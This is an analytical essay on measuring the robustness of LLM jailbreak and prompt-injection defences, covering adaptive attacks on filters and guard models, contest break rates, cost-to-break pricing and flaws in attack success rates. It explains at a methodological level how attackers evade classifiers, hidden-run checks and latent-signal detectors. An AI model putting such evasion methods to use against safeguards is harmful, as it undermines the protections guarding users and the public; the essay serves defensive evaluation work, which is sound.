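| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
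| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 95% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Checks whether input disrupts a secret task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The experiments support comparing two tests of the same defence. MetaSecAlign, for instance, had reported 2% on a benchmark's static attacks, but the figure rose to 96% in the same agent setting under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing one defence with another, because the benchmarks and attacks often differed between defences. PIGuard has the best result in the last column, but its 71% might reflect a better filter, a harder benchmark or an attack that suited it less.

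The prompting defences added so little that the same types of attack worked with and without them. RPO had already made almost no difference in PandaBench, but attacks there succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 98% here. The two studies used different models and judges, so I'd treat that gap only as an illustration.

Defences trained on known attacks did no better. Circuit Breakers removed roughly three-quarters of successful attacks in Xu and Hu's grid, but Nasr's team got past it every time on HarmBench's requests. Image researchers had already found that training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Generating new attacks against the classifier during training gave some, at least against attacks of the same kind.

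The filters are the closest case to the safety classifiers that companies sell. The attacker had an advantage in seeing each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, since a real service would probably reveal only the verdict. But people in the contest also got 123 injections past the filters in the strictest setting. Many of the successful injections looked so much like ordinary office messages that a filter would have to block a lot of real ones to catch them. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, and the STACK attack on layered pipelines shows the same general weakness in defences used in series. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

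Kerckhoffs warned against relying on a secret design, and the evaluation of MELON comes nearest to measuring how much such secrecy helps. MELON runs an agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, something in the material it read is probably controlling it. This defence depends partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time, because the search happened to find attacks that worked only in the first run. With full knowledge, the rate was 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, which wasn't enough to protect the agent.

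On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, human contestants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of contestants broke it, and the two kinds of attacker did not have equal resources.

These results create a new problem for ranking defences. Fixed attacks can leave good defences tied at attack success rates near zero, while an attacker with a nearly unlimited budget can leave almost all defences tied near 100%. A tie near 100% shows that the defences can be broken, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among them.

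### Later tests, and one exception

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had a higher success rate than static ones against every type of defence tested, on both target models.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) studies JBShield, a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal states. Its inventors had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even against attacks partly modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. They needed three successive versions to reach these rates, and the simpler ones did not beat the defence consistently. Had they stopped early, they might have reported that JBShield survives adaptive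 attack. Readers therefore learn fairly little from a paper's claim to have tested adaptive attacks unless they know how hard the attacker tried.

They then built a replacement and attacked it too. Their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time, although it used 13 times the computation. This is encouraging, but the same two people designed both the defence and the attack, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. That is no criticism of their honesty, but a low success rate is stronger evidence when the attacker wanted to break the defence.

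Progent is the exception. It enforces rules outside the model on what an agent may do, so text that misleads the model does not automatically lead to a forbidden action. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a standard attack on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an adaptive attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. In a simulated Slack workspace, the application most open to injection, the success rate was 58% with no defence, 10.8% with Progent under the standard attack and 4.2% with Progent under the adaptive one.

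This may mean that rules outside the model are harder to get around than defences inside it, or that the adaptive attack was poor. The paper allows for both, since it tried one hand-made attack on one weak model. Progent's developers had earlier found rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with their own adaptive attacks, which gives some support to the first explanation. But an attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so a competent adaptive attacker should never do worse than 4.2% here. The 2.6% figure is therefore a better measure of the new attack than of the defence.

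### Equal attackers instead of equal attacks

If every defence gets its own attack, someone can always object that one got an easier attack than the others. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats a comparison as meaningless if the attacks differ in strength. It therefore gives every defence the same task and the same planted text, and leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns.

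The objection is a good one, but it doesn't follow that the attack text has to be identical. Write r(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. A fixed test picks one attack or one collection, a₀, and compares

r(a₀, A) with r(a₀, B).

An adaptive test is trying to compare

max r(a, A) with max r(a, B),

where each maximum covers all the attacks available to someone with a stated level of knowledge, access and budget. The attacker is then the same for A and B, and only the attacks differ. For a buyer this is usually the more relevant comparison, since a real attacker who meets B won't insist on using whatever worked best on A.

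Nobody can calculate these maxima. A tester finds the best attack they can, and its success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Suppose the best attacks found succeed 40% of the time against A and 80% against B. A is probably stronger if the tester searched equally well in both cases, but it might not be if they spent a month on B and an afternoon on A.

Some of the attacker's conditions are easy to equalise. A tester can release the same kind of documentation for each defence and allow the same number of queries or the same amount of computation. The tester can also include all the well-known static attacks from the start, which would prevent a result like Progent's, where the adaptive rate was below the static one. Automation also helps keep the procedure constant while the attacks change. For example, three of the attacks in the task-alignment paper train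 a new attacking model for each pairing tested.

Skill is much harder to equalise. Someone has to choose the search's goal, and a clever choice may matter more than ten times the computation. Derya and Sunar's three versions all modified the same attack, yet only the last reliably beat the defence. One remedy is to have experts spend the same number of hours on each defence. Another is to let the makers of each defence attack their rivals' defences, because they have a reason to try to break them. Neither makes the effort exactly equal, but both would leave a record that readers can judge.

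### An equal-budget test of LADE and four guard models

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) contains a small example of such a test. The paper's defence, LADE, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible first tokens of its answer. When a request is harmful, models with safety training produce a recognisable pattern in these probabilities, even among tokens they are unlikely to choose. LADE blocks a new request if its pattern is close enough to those of a stored set of harmful requests.

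A guard model (another name for a safety classifier) makes the same decision without inspecting the main model. Lee and colleagues compared LADE with four guard models. The main model was always Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the attacker always knew the defence in full.

The attack used an existing gradient method to push the main model towards a harmful answer, with an added objective for getting past each defence. This objective was to lower the guard's harm score when attacking a guard model, and to move the pattern of probabilities away from the stored ones when attacking LADE. Each defence faced 50 harmful prompts, with 200 steps per prompt and 128 candidate changes per step, for a total of 25,600 candidates per prompt.

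The table gives the share of prompts that each defence correctly classified as harmful, so higher is better.

| Defence | Ordinary gradient attack | Adaptive attack | Caught under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 48% | 24 of 50 |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.7% | 22% | 11 of 50 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 100% | 2% | 1 of 50 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 91.7% | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 61.3% | 0% | 0 of 50 |

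LADE, WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3 performed almost equally under the ordinary attack. Under the adaptive attack, LADE caught about twice as many prompts as WildGuard, and Llama-Guard-3 caught almost none. The attacker had the same budget against each defence, so this comparison is more informative than three separate papers in which each developer reported that its defence survived an adaptive attack of unknown strength.

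LADE probably did better than WildGuard against this attack, but with only 50 prompts, the size of its lead is very uncertain. The measured lead was 26 percentage points, and if the two results were independent samples, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true lead anywhere from about 8 to 44 points. One catch in 50 can't be distinguished from none, so the test can't rank the bottom three. The two columns also seem to use different numbers of prompts. A rate of 61.3% is impossible with 50 prompts, and all the figures in the first column would fit 300, perhaps 50 for each of the paper's six main models.

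Lee and colleagues offer a plausible reason for LADE's advantage. An attacker can fool a separate guard model without disturbing the main model much. LADE reads the main model's output, so the attacker has to make that output look harmless while still steering the model towards a harmful answer, and these aims conflict. The table measures only whether the attack evades detection, so it counts a missed prompt against the defence even if the main model then gave no harmful help.

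Another experiment in the paper shows that an equal attack budget does little to guarantee a fair comparison. Lee and colleagues strengthened LADE by storing examples of attacks that had evaded it. When they re-optimised the attack against this strengthened version, its detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The same re-optimised attack reduced the original LADE's detection rate to 24%, half the figure in the table and close to WildGuard's 22%.

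That doesn't make LADE and WildGuard equal, because Lee and colleagues did not run the re-optimised attack on the guard models, and WildGuard might have fallen further too. But 48% was clearly not the worst an attacker could do to LADE. It's hard to say whether the attacks on the guard models were closer to their limits, since Lee and colleagues designed all those attacks as well as LADE. They describe the experiment as a single controlled attack that does not establish general robustness, which seems right. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models and generally prefer attacks that work directly on the text. The experiment would be more convincing if people with no stake in LADE ran several kinds of attacker, each with the same budget.

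### One crowd against many anonymous models

Gray Swan's Arena tests every model against the same pool of human attackers. Contestants try to break anonymous AI models for prize money, and they adapt their attacks to how each model responds. Gray Swan has run 19 of these challenges since September 2024.

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the time needed to break a model varied widely in the first contest. Contestants often needed only minutes to break Chinese laboratories' open models. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants usually broke them within about a day. Every model in the public Arena comes with guardrails, so the results describe a model together with its defences.

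Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. Attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, in 11.4%.

Those rates are comparable only if the people who attacked each model were about equally skilled. Suppose two models are equally robust, and that practised attackers succeed on 6% of their attempts and beginners on 1%. If practised attackers make 20% of the attempts on the first model, its break rate will be 2%. If they make 50% of the attempts on the second, its rate will be 3.5%. The second model would look nearly twice as weak only because practised attackers made a larger share of the attempts on it.

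Skill does seem to vary a great deal. One set of totals on Gray Swan's tracker covers 26 models and 4,508 red-teamers, of whom only 1,179 broke anything. (Some of the others may have tried only once or twice.)

The best evidence on how contestants spread their attempts across models comes from an earlier Arena contest on prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with break rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave each participant a different set of made-up model names, so nobody could start by choosing a model for its reputation. They listed the names alphabetically and made the first model the default, so the default was effectively random.

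But contestants could switch models freely, and they learned which ones were easier to break. This could bias the rates in either direction. If beginners give up on a model that is hard to break and experts stay, its break rate will rise and it will look weaker than it is. If someone keeps submitting variations of an attack that works on an easy model, that model's rate will rise instead. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but this would not remove such variations.

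Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. They point out that most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that they found no clear relation between this number and the break rate. This eases the concern about how many people attacked each model, but not about how skilled they were. Most models were also attacked by only about a third of the participants. If people had chosen models independently, two such models would have shared only around 45 attackers.

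Successful attacks on each model also accumulated at a roughly steady rate per attempt throughout the contest. This suggests that the experts did not move in large numbers from one model to another, because such a move should have changed those models' rates. This check would not reveal an imbalance that lasted from the first day onward, but the random names make one less likely.

All this concerns the earlier contest, and Gray Swan may have run the November one differently. Even so, differences in who attacked each model would have to be extreme to explain the whole November result. If beginners never succeeded and experts were equally successful against every model, a 38-fold gap would require something like experts making 76% of the attempts on Nemotron and 2% of those on GPT-6.1 Terra. That is very hard to believe when the models were anonymous, so GPT-6.1 Terra was almost certainly the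 harder of the two to break. Between models with rates of, say, 2% and 3%, a modest difference in attackers would be enough to explain the gap, so I would not put much weight on their order.

Gray Swan could reduce the problem by assigning contestants to models at random, or by requiring each person to make the same number of attempts on every model. It could then compare the same people's results against two models, which would remove differences in skill between the groups attacking each one. Either rule would take away some of the freedom that attracts good attackers to a contest.

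The models' settings also matter. In the prompt injection contest, the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage, but three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept it. The best and worst models therefore differed in more than their defences.

Comparisons between years are even weaker. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If fewer good attackers take part now, a fall in break rates since 2024 may reflect weaker attacks as well as better defences.

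## The case for measuring the attacker's cost

When defences tie under both fixed and adaptive attacks, a tester can still compare how much an attacker has to spend to break each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states, "Every frontier AI model has a price to break," and FAR.AI treats a higher price as the sign of a better-defended model.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take the idea of measuring an attacker's effort from older computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort an intruder needs to break it. Safe makers similarly advertise how many minutes a safe withstood a stated set of tools. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts records a 100% attack success rate for both,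 although the second model took ten times the effort to break.

Real attackers have limited budgets and choose the method that gives the best return. A defender therefore only has to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the people likely to try them, even if some attacks could still succeed.

Others think the amount of computing an attack needs hardly matters if it is small. Nasr and colleagues' generous attack budgets reflect the view that a defence isn't secure if ordinary computing resources can break it, and that there's little point in measuring exactly how little computing that took. The hardware figures in *Risk Under Pressure* lend this some support. The most demanding attack in the study needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The less demanding attacks needed 9 to 18 seconds. Many of the models failed against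 at least one of these attacks more than half the time, and computing needs this small wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

The cryptographers' standard also measures how much work an attack takes, and it requires more than anyone could do. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much work an attack must take before a defence counts as protection. Defences can be ranked by the attacker's cost without settling this, but the ranking can't show that the top defence is good enough.

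### How FAR.AI calculates a price

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has their toolkit and wants one universal jailbreak in one domain. The attacker works through candidate attacks in random order. Each candidate first goes through the cheap eight-request screen from FAR.AI's own test. Survivors get a full test on 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that works on at least 75% of them. The expected cost is

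cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

The first term, c, is the average price of one attempt. It depends on how much text the attempt uses and what the developer charges for that text.

The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate, where s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and those that pass get 95 more, for a total of 103. If 5% of candidates pass, the average is 12.75 attempts, compared with 103 for an attacker who skips the screen.

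The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants to tell a candidate that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. The attacker will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one by mistake, and wants an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. The normal distribution gives multipliers of 1.645 and 0.842 for these two probabilities, so the required number is

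[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² = [(0.712 + 0.301) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. An attacker who wanted to detect a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would need 441 requests.

The attacker would need a pass mark of about 85 successes out of 103 requests to achieve both of those error rates. The cost formula sets the pass mark at 75% of 103, or 78. It therefore assumes a less demanding attacker than the sample size implies, which lowers the estimated cost somewhat. The 103 requests are also hypothetical, since FAR.AI's dataset has only 72 per domain.

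The third term, V / W, is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. V is the number in the pool, which is 1,000 for the random search. W adds up every candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the full test. If W is 10, the attacker expects to go through about 100 candidates. (Before calculating these chances, Timm and colleagues adjust each measured success rate for the full test. They treat 50% or less as worthless and 90% or more as certain to work.)

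The last term, R, corrects for near-duplicates, since ten working jailbreaks might all be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between each pair of candidates by dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every candidate uses. For ten candidates that are equally likely to work, R is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if every pair has an overlap of one half, and 10 if all are identical.

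In an invented example, the price is 2 cents per attempt, the pass rate on the screen is 5%, W is 10 and R is 2. The cost is then $0.02 × 12.75 × 100 × 2, or $51.

R is the hardest term to justify as part of a price. An attacker who draws candidates at random from this pool will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how easily the developer could repair the model, because one fix might stop all ten versions of the same idea.

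### What the prices show

The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by this method.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
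| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four domains where both have a price. This order held when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, but the prices changed a lot. Without the screen, they rise by a factor of roughly 5 to 11, and Gemini's price in cyber goes from $581 to about $6,200. The ranking is much more reliable than any of the dollar figures, which also leave out the work of building the toolkit and so aren't what a newcomer would have to pay.

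FAR.AI's headline prices of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a simpler calculation, in which Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is the average cost per jailbreak for somebody who collects them all. It doesn't account for near-duplicates or the cost of making sure a jailbreak is reliable.

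The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to attack by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four priced domains by the fuller method, at $206. This may be because many of its cyber jailbreaks are variations on one idea, or because many only just reach 75%. A developer using these figures to decide which domain to repair first would reach opposite conclusions about cyber depending on the method.

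### What "over $14,200" means

Where the search found no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite price. Timm and colleagues instead set W to about 3, using the same 95% limit as before of roughly three successes in 1,000 draws (the "rule of three"). The attacker would then have to try at least 334 candidates on average, which the formula converts into a minimum price.

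This minimum depends on how many candidates the tester tried. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks without success, the minimum would have doubled even though the model was the same. The minimum also applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

FAR.AI's bound covers only attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the bound in cyber is $14,200. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in that domain, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Neither finding contradicts the bound, because those testers weren't drawing random combinations from FAR.AI's list.

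Four models with different prices share one bound, which is odd because the formula multiplies by the price of an attempt on each model. Timm and colleagues must have used a common price, which they don't state, for the empty cells. With 334 candidates, 103 attempts for each and no correction for near-duplicates, $14,200 works out at about 41 cents per attempt.

Grok 4.5 seems to be much cheaper to attack than that. At $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, the random search cost about $3,650. It made at least 40,000 attempts (1,000 attacks on eight requests in each of five domains), so each attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, Grok's bound in biology would be about $3,100, or about $240 if the screen rejected nearly every candidate after eight attempts.

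The bound is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates. By the formula, that can happen only if almost every candidate passes the screen, which is hard to believe of models that resisted every attack. The bound therefore seems to include the cost of all 103 attempts for each candidate. It would be fairer to compare it with the costs for an attacker who doesn't screen, which are $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5. The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is then at least 15-fold to 20-fold. FAR.AI's announcement compares $58 with more than $14,000, which suggests a gap of at least 240-fold, but those two numbers come from different methods. The true gap could be larger than either figure, since nobody knows what it would cost to break the strongest models.

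Using each developer's own prices also means that a developer could double its score by doubling its charges, without improving its safeguards. A common price for all models would avoid this, but only if FAR.AI applied it to the weak models as well as to the empty cells.

The biology bounds have a further weakness. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 responses hand-labelled by their own red-teamers. The judge rarely labelled a failure as a success, but it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biology attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses probably aren't spread so evenly, because the judge also missed 27% in explosives, which would have kept every attack there below 75% too, and the search still found universal jailbreaks.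 But some of the apparent strength in biology could come from the judge's errors.

### Counting queries

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures cost in target calls, the number of responses the attacker requests from the model under attack. Every attack on a hosted model requires these calls, and a tester can count them without knowing the model's internals. They also put a real attacker at risk, since a developer may notice repeated suspicious requests and close the account.

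The study compares attacks, but its results also matter for comparing defences. On a small Llama model, an attack called TAP, which uses a language model to keep rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, an attack that tries random variations of the prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. By 100 calls, Best-of-N had the higher success rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP. Testers who allowed five calls would therefore disagree with testers who allowed 100 about which attack a defence most needed to stop.

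Giving every attacker 100 calls doesn't produce a single ranking of models either. Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% of requests against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% against GPT-4o, so GPT-4o looks stronger. TAP succeeded on 22.5% against gpt-oss-120b and 85.0% against GPT-4o, which makes GPT-4o look far weaker.

The most effective attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 97.0% to 99.5% of requests against all five models tested, so the models are nearly tied on success rate. The average number of calls separates them a little, ranging from 2.5 for the small Llama model to 7.1 for gpt-oss-120b. But He and colleagues count a request that never succeeds as 100 calls, so the 3% of requests that failed on gpt-oss-120b account for 3 of its average 7.1 calls.

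Counting only calls to the target also leaves out work that the attacker does elsewhere. ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it first calls its own helper model many times to polish the prompt. He and colleagues count helper calls separately, and found that no automated attack used the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. An attacker with plenty of computing power and one account would care most about target calls, while someone with many accounts and little computing power might accept more target calls in exchange for fewer helper calls.

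### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues combine these quantities into one number, the total arithmetic operations performed by the target, any helper model and the judge. They estimate the operations needed to process text as 2 × N × L, where N is the model's number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A gradient-based attack needs much more computation per step because it tests 128 candidate changes before it sends anything.

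The study tested three attacks on ten open-weight models, with up to ten queries per request. For eight of the models, the table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed before half the requests had succeeded. Higher numbers are better for the defender. Tulu 3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of training.

| Model | Gradient attack | Attack by a rewriting model | Attack with fixed templates |
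|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, first training stage | Never reached | Never reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, second stage | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, final stage | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Never reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

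The final version of Tulu 3, the one most people would use, cost the attacker less to break than the version after the first stage. Extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the attacker's cost with the rewriting model but lowered it with the gradient attack, which had never succeeded on half the requests against the ordinary version. Within a single model, the cost also varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

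Real attackers can choose the cheapest attack, which is the fixed-template attack for every model in the table. In that column, the best model costs only about six times as much to break as the worst. A developer could advertise the 521 in the gradient column, but an attacker using templates would need only 41.

Part of the computation an attack needs reflects the size of the model. Breaking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with gradients took 20 times the computation needed for the smallest version, but each step on a larger model takes more computation even if the model is no harder to fool. FAR.AI's prices are distorted in the same way, making a more expensive model look safer. Some of the smallest figures in the table are also lower than the paper's own formula gives for a single attempt, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute amounts.

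An attacker may be able to do most of the computation on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradients to develop attacks on one open-weight model, then tried those attacks on a different one, where they succeeded 15% of the time. That rate is low, but the attacks required no gradient steps on the target. For a closed model, a tester can't calculate the computation without knowing the model's size, which is He and colleagues' main objection to this scale.

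### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Success rates would not have shown this 42-fold increase, because the experts broke every system they tested. Davies credits developers' engineering work for the increase. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

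Of all these scales, expert hours most closely reflect the effort of a skilled attacker who adapts to the defence, and they don't depend on a developer's prices or a model's size. But they vary with the experts chosen, so a model that took seven hours to break might have taken different people four or twelve. Someone who has just spent a week breaking one model may also break its successor quickly because of what they learned. A fair comparison would need several experts per model, who attack the models in different orders.

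None of these scales measures how much effort a second attacker needs. Finding the jailbreak took seven hours, but if the discoverer posts it online, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

### From effort to acceptable risk

Whether seven hours is enough depends on whom the safeguard has to stop. The Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts from that question. The developer states its requirement, then gathers evidence and explains why it is sufficient. The developer also plans how to reassess the safeguards after launch, since the effort an attack takes can fall suddenly.

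*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, including researchers at the Institute, shows how a developer might use the effort needed to evade its safeguards to estimate the harm from misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It puts this estimate into a model of how many people would attempt misuse, how many would give up, and how much harm the rest could do. It then compares the expected harm with the level it has decided to accept.

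Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seek help with a weapon, and that each one who gets it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people. With no safeguards, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If evading the safeguards takes 40 hours and only 5% of these people would persist that long, the expected toll falls to 5. A developer whose limit was 10 expected deaths a year could argue that the safeguards suffice.

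Doubling the effort an attack requires from 40 hours to 80 might achieve little more if most people who would persist for 40 hours would also persist for 80, or it might stop nearly all of them. A safeguard that takes twice as long to beat therefore doesn't necessarily halve the risk. Two developers with the same seven-hour result could also reach opposite conclusions if one is worried about impulsive amateurs and the other about a well-funded group. Red teams can measure how long an attack takes, but there is very little evidence on how long would-be attackers keep trying.

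### How much a jailbreak gives away

An attacker weighs the cost of a jailbreak against the value of what it produces. Timm and colleagues check whether a response is detailed and relevant, but not whether it is accurate or how much it would help someone. A jailbreak that costs $100 and produces information found in a library book is less worrying than one that costs $10,000 and produces something no other tool can.

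Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easily someone could use it. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

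Anthropic has published a draft scale of its own for cybersecurity, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from adding scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
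- How easily could an attacker find the technique?

The last two scores measure the attacker's cost, and the first two measure what the attacker gains. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 whatever the others are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

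Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the calculated level but not to lower it, which is a sensible limit on a company grading its own product. The discoverability score is less stable. It is zero while a trusted researcher keeps a technique confidential and at its maximum once the technique is public, so the level could jump in a day with no change in the model.

The severity of jailbreaks became a practical question with Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to it a few days after launch because of an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". (One of the article's authors worked on FAR.AI's test.) Anthropic has since restored access worldwide. It published its draft scale at the same time, partly to give developers and governments common terms for discussing the risk of a jailbreak.

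A narrow jailbreak wouldn't affect FAR.AI's price, because the price counts only universal jailbreaks. It would score low for breadth on Anthropic's scale, but it wouldn't necessarily be rated minor. Its level would also depend on whether Fable 5 had found something that other available models couldn't, and Anthropic's rules allow a single severe result to raise the level, however narrow the technique.

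## The case against comparing many published success rates

Dollar prices, query counts and break rates all depend on decisions about which attacks succeeded and how to add them up. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies make these decisions so differently, and often so badly, that many published comparisons can't show which system is safer. They don't object to red-teaming itself, since a single working jailbreak is enough to prove that a defence can fail, even without a success rate.

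They use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. That is true of those patients. A doctor who expects the treatment to help other people is making an inference beyond the trial, and one who calls it "superior" is also assuming that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects. But if the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the two figures would measure different things, and adding more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

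Like a survival rate, an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. The threat model (the success criteria, the mix of harmful requests and the attacker's conditions) and the rule for combining several attempts determine which probability it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing two rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing; the probabilities of surviving two years and three years, for example, are not. The second, "measurement validity", is that each published rate soundly measures its probability.

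### One attempt against 392

Their main example compares two attacks, but the same mistake can spoil a comparison of defences. According to its developers, an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, while an established gradient attack succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, which control how random the model's output is. A scoring model then picked the most promising response. The gradient attack got only one response per request.

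If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of tries, the attack success rate is 1% when each try is counted separately. If an attack instead counts as successful when at least one of 392 independent tries works, the rate is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 requests and 49 responses per request at every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the output became more random. The extra randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance can produce at least one success in 49 tries, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from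 counting a request as a success if any of its responses succeeded.

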